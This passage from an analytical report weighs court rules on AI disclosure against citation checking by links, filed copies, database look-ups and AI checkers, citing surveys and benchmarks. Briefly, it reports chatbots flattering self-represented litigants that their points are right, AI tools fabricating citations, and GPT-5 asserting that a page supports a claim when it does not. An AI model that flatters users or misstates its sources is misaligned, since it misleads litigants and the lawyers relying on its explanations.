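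Lawyers also have other reasons to avoid using AI. In a survey sponsored by the consultancy Secretariat (2026), the leading barriers to adoption were privacy and confidentiality (57%), hallucinations (46%) and cost (40%). LawNext's *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reports that 46% cited data security as a significant barrier to firm-wide adoption. Among Texas lawyers who choose not to use AI, 59% gave ethical concerns as a reason. Those concerns might include fear of breaking a judge's order, but they could equally be about confidentiality. None of these surveys seems to have included a question about whether court rules discouraged lawyers from using AI.

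Rising use does not rule out a chilling effect, because use might have risen faster without the rules. Suppose lawyers used AI for 20% of briefs in 2024 and 45% in 2026, but would have reached 50% without the rules. Use would have more than doubled, but the rules would have deterred lawyers from using AI in one in ten of the briefs for which they would otherwise have used it. In Law360's survey, 56% of in-house lawyers used AI at least three times a week, nine percentage points more than lawyers at firms. In-house lawyers generally file less in court, so the gap could reflect court rules. It could also reflect clients who forbid their outside lawyers to use AI, or firms that bill by the hour and gain less from saving time.

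Comparing judges within one federal district would be a better test. If standing orders deter AI use, a detector like the one Shah and Levy ran should flag fewer briefs filed before judges who have orders than before colleagues who don't. The researcher would have to use motions and briefs, because plaintiffs write their complaints before they know which judge will get the case. Part of any drop would still come from lawyers who used AI and disguised it better.

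Canada's Federal Court has received only a handful of AI declarations, which suggests that people are failing to declare their AI use more than they are avoiding AI. If the rule had frightened people away from AI, the court would also have received few AI-written documents, but undeclared use has kept coming to light. In *Okogun v. Canada*, a 2026 immigration case that Sookman describes, a self-represented man cited case law that didn't exist and acknowledged using AI when the judge asked him at the hearing.

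Lawyers may disclose AI use just as rarely when no judge is involved. The Law Gazette reports that only 7% of clients in a British and Irish survey remembered their lawyer disclosing that AI was used in their matter. Some of the lawyers may not have used it, and some clients will have forgotten. People who stopped using AI because of a rule are even harder to count, since they leave no fake citations and have nothing to declare. The evidence therefore shows that many people don't disclose their AI use, but it doesn't show that the rules deter few people from using it.

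### What disclosure does to trust

Filers who stay silent about using AI may have judged the risks correctly. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. They ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. In the examples that others have described, only the disclosure changed. According to *AI transparency with customers*, a summary of the research by the vendor Datbot, investors' trust in an advertiser fell by 18% when they learned that AI had helped make the advertisement, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%.

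Schilke and Reimann's findings suggest that it would be hard to write a disclosure rule that doesn't reduce trust. They found that trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, and different wordings did not prevent this. They attribute the loss to legitimacy, because people saw the work as less properly done. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear.

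Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. That gives people a reason to disclose, but only if exposure is likely enough. Let *d* be the trust a filer loses by disclosing, *e* the trust lost through exposure and *p* the chance of exposure. A filer who cares only about trust does better by staying silent when

*p* × *e* < *d*

If being found out for using AI reduces trust twice as much as disclosing it, a lawyer loses less trust on average by staying silent as long as the chance of being found out is below 50%. That chance is far smaller for a lawyer who has checked every citation. The loss of trust therefore falls mainly on people who use AI carefully and follow the rule.

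Judges may react differently from investors and design clients. A judge can read the cited cases, and so shouldn't reject a sound legal argument because AI helped write it. Trust matters more when a judge has to decide whether to believe a lawyer's excuse for missing a deadline, or doesn't have time to read everything. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with judges. It would be easy to give a few hundred of them the same brief with and without a declaration.

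Defenders of the rules mainly respond by pointing to promises like the one Canada's Federal Court makes, that a declaration will not by itself lead to an adverse inference. Such a promise is useful because a party can cite it if a judge's reasons treat the AI use as a fault. But it only governs the conclusions a judge may draw, and the experiments suggest that readers will still think less of the filer.

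The penalty may shrink as AI becomes more common and more reliable, though the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* says this is still unclear. If most filings carried a declaration, readers would have little reason to think worse of any one of them, but also little reason to check it more closely. A court that wants disclosure to be useful must therefore accept some stigma.

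### People without lawyers

AI gives self-represented litigants drafting help they previously could not afford. Chief Justice Paquette of Quebec told Mach that many of their filings are clearer, better organised and closer to the structure a court expects, which she called "not a trivial benefit". Justice Hinkley of Alberta, who used to receive handwritten documents and text plainly copied from the internet, said that "the format gap has closed".

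He saw no similar improvement in the arguments. Litigants understand their cases about as well as before, and he finds it harder to talk them out of bad points, perhaps because chatbots keep telling them they are right. Filings have also become longer. The applications Paquette has to read from people whom courts have already labelled vexatious are now longer and more sophisticated. Cohen-Sasson, who examined about 2.8 million US federal civil filings, concludes that AI may help more people get into court but does not necessarily help them succeed there.

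At least one English judge has treated AI research as an ordinary expense of running a case. Rose (2026), in *Court allows successful LiPs to recover cost of AI legal research tool*, reports that the High Court let successful litigants in person recover the £1,488 they had paid to subscribe to the tool. Most litigants will use something cheaper, and a weak free model is more likely to give them invented cases.

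Bans are the rules most likely to hurt people without lawyers. Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern University, told Law360 that a ban takes a valuable resource away from people who can't afford a lawyer and don't qualify for legal aid. He also said it was unclear whether bans cover AI tools that legal aid organisations provide. Exemptions can make the inequality worse. The federal court in western North Carolina allows AI inside traditional legal research tools, so lawyers with a Westlaw subscription can use AI for research, but litigants who only have a free chatbot can't.

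Even a one-sentence declaration of AI use can burden a self-represented litigant more than a lawyer. The litigant first has to find the rule and recognise that it applies. If the declaration makes the judge less trusting, a lawyer whom the judge has known for years can probably recover more easily than a litigant with no reputation in that court. Where a rule also requires certification, the litigant may not know how to do the work involved. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), New York's model rule, which judges can choose to adopt, gives self-represented AI users the same duties of review and certification as lawyers. The paper found no research on whether these litigants can judge the quality of AI-written legal text.

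Grossman, Grimm and Brown nevertheless see no problem with requiring self-represented litigants to disclose AI help. They compare this to rules in some places that require disclosure when a lawyer helps with a litigant's document without appearing in the case. Pratter made the same comparison about her own order. The precedent is imperfect, because the article also cites a 2007 American Bar Association opinion that found nothing unethical in lawyers giving such help without disclosing it. It is also odd that they accept a disclosure requirement for the people with the least access to other help, after arguing that disclosure orders discourage AI use.

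Courts have an interest in knowing whether a filing was prepared with AI. Paquette fears that a single ruling based on fabricated material would badly damage public trust in the courts. A declaration of AI use might prompt a judge to look for such material, but the Civil Justice Council noted that judges already know they can't rely on a self-represented litigant's account of the law as they rely on a lawyer's professional duties. A declaration from such a litigant is therefore less useful to a judge than it might seem. The council was reluctant to discourage these litigants from using AI, because it could improve their access to justice.

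Beyond his concern about declarations, Sookman worries that courts hold people to lawyers' standards when they don't understand how a chatbot works or what the court expects of them. He calls this understandable but asks whether courts could balance it better against access to justice. In *Okogun*, the Federal Court said that responsibility for AI-generated material applied equally to people with and without lawyers. Alberta's Court of Appeal has warned both groups not to expect leniency if they ignore clear requirements. Several tribunals in British Columbia and Ontario have decided that they don't have to answer arguments based on law that doesn't exist, so a litigant's argument may go unanswered even if the grievance is genuine.

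Most of the harm in Sookman's examples came from relying on bad AI output rather than from having to declare it. In one British Columbia case, a woman suing an equine clinic asked ChatGPT to list the signs that a horse needs dental work and to review the clinic's records. The tribunal gave the answers no weight. A declaration would not have made them admissible, but a plain warning before she filed might have led her to get a vet's opinion. Sookman mainly wants more education and practical help, including lawyers who can advise clients on using AI responsibly.

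## Checking citations directly instead of asking about AI

A court can check the citations in a filing without knowing who or what wrote them. It could require a link to each cited source or a copy of every cited case, or it could run the filing through software that looks up the citations. No court seems to have published results for any of these methods, so the evidence is limited to how they work and tests of the software.

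A brief might have ten citations, seven of them sound. Of the other three, one is to an invented case, one misquotes a real case, and one cites a real case for a point the court did not decide.

If the filer complied with a disclosure rule, the brief would state that AI helped write it, but the reader would still have to check all ten citations to find the three bad ones. A general citation certificate makes the filer answerable for the kinds of errors listed in it. Florida's wording clearly covers the invented case, arguably covers the misquotation and may not cover the third error, while the Tenth Circuit's wording covers all three. But a certificate helps catch errors only if signing it leads someone to check the citations, and critics who call certificates boilerplate doubt that it does.

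### A link from every citation

Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, wrote the National Law Review commentary that dismissed AI certificates as paperwork. He would instead require a working link in every citation to a case, statute or regulation. The link would have to go to an official government source or a reputable database that the court can reasonably access. To add the link, the filer has to search for the authority and open its page, so anyone citing an invented case should discover before filing that it doesn't exist.

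In the ten-citation brief, that search should expose the invented case. The other two bad citations would have working links. A link would let a reader check the quotation against the opinion in one click, but it wouldn't show that the quotation needs checking.

The search happens only if a person makes the links. Tyler Maulsby, an ethics specialist who represented Schwartz in *Mata*, says in Law360's *Attys Split Over Mandatory Hyperlinks To Curb Fake AI Cases* that AI can also make up web addresses. He adds that most leading legal AI tools already supply links, yet lawyers have still filed fake cases. A court's filing system could catch bad links, like those in *Ko v. Li*, by opening each one and comparing the case name on the page with the name in the brief, but Roberts's model rule doesn't include that step.

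This method would take filers time. If finding and linking a case takes two minutes, ten links take 20 minutes, or $100 of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour. Careful lawyers already do most of that work. Maulsby expects small firms to struggle more than large ones, which have staff to add and check the links.

Access is a bigger problem. Daniel Ho of Stanford told Law360 that links into expensive research databases make it hard for outsiders to verify a citation. Under Roberts's rule, a link only has to open for the court, so an opponent without a Westlaw subscription might reach a login page. The rule also exempts self-represented litigants unless the judge orders otherwise, which saves them some work but leaves out the people behind most flagged US cases. Ontario's Superior Court asks for links to public sources where possible, which is better for people without subscriptions.

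New York has had a version of the rule since 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Its Commercial Division, which handles business disputes, requires links to documents in the court's electronic file. Judges may also require links to legal authorities, and the order encourages parties to include them even when they don't. Nobody seems to have studied whether fake citations are rarer in that court. In March 2026, eDiscovery Today's *Will Requiring Mandatory Hyperlinks* repeated a claim that Illinois would be the first court system to formalise Roberts's rule. But Law360 reported that nobody had formally implemented it, and Illinois does not appear to have done so since.

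### A copy of every cited case

Ryan Walter's June 2026 proposal in National Law Review relies less on the filer's diligence. Lawyers would download each case as they used it and file the copies in an "authentication folder". The court's e-filing system would check the brief's table of authorities against the folder and reject the filing if any case was missing.

The system would reject the ten-citation brief because the filer has no copy of the invented case. Once the filer deleted that citation, the system would accept the brief with the other two errors still in it. Software could easily search the attached opinions for each quotation, which would catch the misquotation. Walter doesn't propose this, but it would be a sensible addition.

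He argues that a hallucinated case "would have no text" and so could never pass. But in *Mata*, the lawyers answered an order for copies with made-up excerpts, and software that only looked for a matching document would have accepted them. To catch the fakes, the court would have to compare each copy with a trusted text, and if it already has that text, it doesn't need the copy.

Filers would pay to collect the cases, and courts would pay to modify their systems and store the files. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected had more than 1,000 citations, so its folder could have held hundreds of opinions. Many short motions have no table of authorities, so the software would have to find their citations in the text.

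Walter says that filers could comply without advanced research tools. That is true for cases on free websites, but some opinions are available only from commercial providers, which can charge up to $100 per query, according to Liu and colleagues. A self-represented litigant might have to drop a good authority because a copy costs too much. On the other hand, an opponent without a subscription would receive every cited case free, while a Westlaw link would not give them access.

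Federal appeals courts already have a narrower rule. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* (2026) notes that Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 32.1(b) requires lawyers to file copies of some unpublished decisions, and proposes a similar rule for trial courts. Lawyers often cite these decisions by Westlaw number, which people without Westlaw can't look up and chatbots often invent. Requiring copies only of cases that readers can't find for free would avoid most of the bulk of Walter's folder.

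### Software that looks up the citations

A citation checker extracts each citation from a document and looks it up. Some tools also check whether the document's quotations appear in the cited opinion and whether the opinion supports the sentence that cites it. The filer can run the check before filing, the court can run it when the document arrives, or the opponent can run it afterwards.

The simple look-up costs almost nothing. CourtListener, a free US case-law database run by the non-profit Free Law Project, lets anyone look up one citation at a time. Developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). In the ten-citation brief, the look-up would find the invented case but miss the other two errors. Hicks acknowledges that a person still has to read a case to know whether it supports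 the argument.

If the court checks citations, the public pays and every filer gets the same scrutiny, with or without a lawyer. California judges already have to verify more authorities themselves, and Slomanson (2026) warns in *Courts ordered to police AI without a budget* that this could strain under-resourced courts. If the opposing side checks them, that side pays, and an opponent without a lawyer may not know how. Opposing lawyers do have a financial reason to check, since missing a fake citation can cost their side a fee award, as in *Noland*.

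Courts have barely tried automated screening. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, suggest screening documents at or before filing. They mention a tool that Stanford and Los Angeles County developed to find defects in default judgments, which courts enter against people who don't respond to a lawsuit. The tool is a useful precedent, but it wasn't built to find fake cases.

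### How accurate are the checkers?

Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real appellate briefs written before ChatGPT, then asked AI models to find them. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, including 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misstated holdings. In an earlier version of the test, it found every nonexistent case, but the researchers had given those cases implausible volume or page numbers, which a chatbot might not do. GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references, partly because free copies of opinions often lack page numbers.

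GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged contained an inserted error. Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.8, was right about 76.1% of the passages it flagged but found only 62.8% of the inserted errors. A few of the passages counted as false alarms contained real mistakes by the original lawyers, such as "216 F.3d" for "276 F.3d".

If these rates applied to the ten-citation brief, GPT-5 would find all three errors about 79% of the time. It would wrongly flag about three of the seven sound citations. Claude Code would find about two of the three errors and wrongly flag one sound citation in every two briefs. These conversions are rough because they treat each flag as a separate citation and assume the checker finds or misses each error independently.

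Many false alarms occur because no free database is complete. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener's look-up could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, while GPT-5 searched elsewhere and flagged 25%. If a court's database lacked 5% of genuine citations and the court rejected every brief with a citation it couldn't find, it would reject 40% of briefs with ten genuine citations. Filers who cite obscure or unpublished cases would suffer most. A court should therefore ask the filer for a copy of the case when the look-up fails, and reject the brief only if the filer doesn't provide one.

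Checking whether a case supports an argument is harder. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave 14 model configurations a passage of legal writing and the text it cited. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models noticed 93% to 100% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they noticed between 52% and 83% of the errors in legal briefs, and fewer in court opinions. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages GPT-5 accepted, it claimed the page expressly contained support that wasn't there, which could easily have misled a lawyer who read only its explanation.

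Claude Opus 4.6 raised the fewest false alarms in Verma's test, wrongly flagging 5.4% of sound citations in briefs, but it missed 46% of the wrong pages. Even a 5.4% false-alarm rate would mean a 32% chance of at least one false alarm among the seven sound citations. GPT-4o flagged about half of all sound citations. Telling the models to check the page more strictly led them to find more errors but also to reject more sound citations.

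Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, reported better results when models had the whole opinion. The best of seven models, Gemini 3 Flash, correctly classified 97% of 3,396 claims about New York appeals court decisions, but it had also helped prepare the test material, which may have given it an advantage. Overall, the seven models accepted 4.3% of claims that the opinion contradicted and 15.4% of claims it didn't address. The second figure matters more for the ten-citation brief, since a case cited for the wrong point often doesn't address that point.

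None of these tests includes the models released this autumn, which may do better. The time and computation needed for checking are also uncertain. GPT-5 took an average of 15 steps to check an excerpt that typically had two citations, and it reached its limit of 30 steps in 29.5% of excerpts. An open-source checker from Georgia Tech processes a whole document in about eight minutes, according to the university's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026). The university tested it on 26 filings that all contained false citations but didn't give an accuracy figure.

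| Method | Invented case | Misquoted case | Real case, wrong point | Seven sound citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Found only if a reader checks | Found only if a reader checks | Found only if a reader checks | Unaffected |
| Certificate, Florida's wording | Covered; found if the signer looks it up | Arguably covered | Doubtful | Unaffected |
| Certificate, Tenth Circuit's wording | Covered; found if the signer looks it up | Covered; found if the signer compares the text | Covered; found if the signer reads the case | Unaffected |
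| Links | Found when the filer searches or someone opens a bad link | Missed, but easier for a reader to check | Missed, but easier for a reader to check | Need links or an exemption |
| Filed copies | Rejected, unless the filer supplies a fake opinion | Missed, unless software searches the copy | Missed | Rejected if a copy is missing |
| Database look-up | Found | Missed | Missed | Flagged if missing from the database |
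| AI checker with the opinions (GPT-5 in Liu and colleagues' test) | Almost always found | Found about 95% of the time | Found about 83% of the time | About three wrongly flagged |

### Courts make citation errors too

An audit of Canadian Federal Court decisions shows that wrong citations don't have to come from AI. *Organization's audit of Federal Court decisions finds dozens of inaccurate citations* (Mach, 2026) reports that Courtready, which provides legal research tools, checked nearly 2,500 decisions published between January 2025 and August 2026. The company found 38 that paired a case name with the wrong neutral citation, the code a court gives each ruling. Its software compared names with citations, and its staff then read both the decision and the ruling the citation led to.

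That is about one decision in 65. The rate per citation must be much lower, since each decision can cite many cases. Tom Macintosh Zheng, Courtready's co-founder, called the accuracy very high and described the errors as innocent mistakes. He worried that people would wrongly blame AI for them. Alan Diner, now the court's chief justice, said it would review the decisions and make the necessary corrections.

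The audit shows that a mismatch alone doesn't prove that someone used AI or was careless enough to deserve a penalty, so a filing check should give filers a chance to correct it. A litigant can also copy a wrong citation from a judgment in good faith and have an automated system reject it, so courts that check filers' citations should check their own before publication. A look-up would take little effort, and staff could resolve the few false alarms.

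The audit did not test quotations or whether the cited cases supported the court's reasoning, so it provides little evidence about more serious errors, which can also happen. According to Illinois Courts, two US federal judges withdrew rulings after acknowledging that their staff had used AI tools that fabricated citations. A false citation in a ruling can do more damage than one in a brief, because later filers and judges may rely on it. Courts also have better access to legal databases than many of the people whose work they check.

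### Are invented cases giving way to misdescribed ones?

Links, filed copies and simple look-ups will catch a shrinking share of AI errors if those errors are shifting from invented cases to misdescribed ones. The Fifth Circuit has noticed such a shift. The Illinois brief that led to the $59,500 order contained 14 misrepresented legal propositions, according to UIC Law Library. For *Tolbert v. State*, a Georgia appeal decided in January 2026, Charlotin's database records false quotations, a misrepresented case and an overturned one, but no invented case.

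*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how an error can get past a quotation check. The plaintiffs' lawyer used AI to revise a brief, and the revised brief attributed made-up quotations to real cases. After the other side complained, he filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions in place, according to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Software could have caught the made-up quotations by searching the opinions for the exact words. The correction would have passed the same search because it had no quotations left to check.

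The overall figures don't yet prove a shift away from fabricated citations. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) found that they were still the most common type of error up to mid-December 2025. Demir's later count found misdescribed authorities in 42% of cases on one tracker, but that total covers several years, so it can't show a trend. There is also still no settled way to classify hallucinations, according to UNC Law Library. Barrister Magazine's *AI Hallucinations and the Discipline of Legal Authority* divides them into eight types.

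The share of misdescribed authorities could also rise without the problem getting worse. Suppose courts flag 100 invented cases and 60 misdescribed ones in a year. If better tools halve the number of invented cases, the misdescribed share rises from 38% to 55%, although there are still 60 of them. Judges may also find more misdescribed cases simply because they have started reading the authorities more closely. Misdescribed authorities may well be a growing share of errors, because looking up a citation only reveals whether the case exists. Newer models don't always invent fewer citations, though, as Liu and colleagues found with GPT-5.1. It is unknown whether filers misdescribe more cases than they used to.

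A filing can also rely on a case that a later court has overturned. The case exists, the quotation may be exact and the original holding may support the argument, so even a good AI checker could approve the citation if it reads only the cited opinion. Hicks describes research by Harvey, a legal AI company, in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. Lawyers catch this problem with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. The established citators require a paid subscription, but Free Law Project is building a free one.
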